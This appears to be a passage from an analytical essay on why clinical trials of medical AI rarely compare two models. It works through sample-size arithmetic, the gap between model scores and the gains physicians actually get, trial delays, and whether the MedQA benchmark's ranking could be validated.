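Most trials compare one model with no model. Goh's trials tested GPT-4, and the Penda trial tested AI Consult. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial that followed up on Goh's first result, tested a custom version of GPT-4 designed to work with clinicians on diagnosis. Such trials can show whether a model helps, but not whether a model with a higher MedQA score would help more.

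This is partly because regulators, hospitals and patients mostly want to know whether AI improves care at all. It's also because comparing two models takes far more people. Suppose one model leads to treatment failure in a share p₁ of patients and another in a share p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

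patients per model. If the shares are 2.0% and 1.5%, n is about 10,800, already more than the whole Penda trial. If they are 1.5% and 1.4%, which seems more realistic for two good models, n is about 224,000. The real numbers would be higher still, because patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results.

Trials with written cases need fewer people, but still many. Judging by the confidence interval in Goh's first trial, the same design would need more than 900 physicians to reliably detect a 2-point difference between two groups.

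The difference between two models may also shrink once people use them. In that trial, GPT-4 scored 16 points higher than unaided physicians, but physicians with access to it scored only 2 points higher. If an eighth of any advantage carries over to the user, a 4-point gap between two models becomes half a point. The true fraction is very uncertain and may be larger for newer models or for doctors with more practice.

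Trials are also slow. The Penda researchers enrolled their last patient in July 2025 and published in June 2026, when doctors in other studies were already rating answers from GPT-5.5. A ranking from a trial like this would mostly cover models that hospitals no longer buy.

Wu's design offers a cheaper option because each physician worked under all three conditions, which reduced the effect of differences between physicians. Researchers could replace the no-AI condition with a second model and see which model leads to better plans. But that would compare only one pair of models, and MedQA has a 50% chance of ordering one pair correctly by luck. Even if the results of five separate trials with different pairs all matched MedQA's ordering, the probability of that happening by luck would be 1 in 32.
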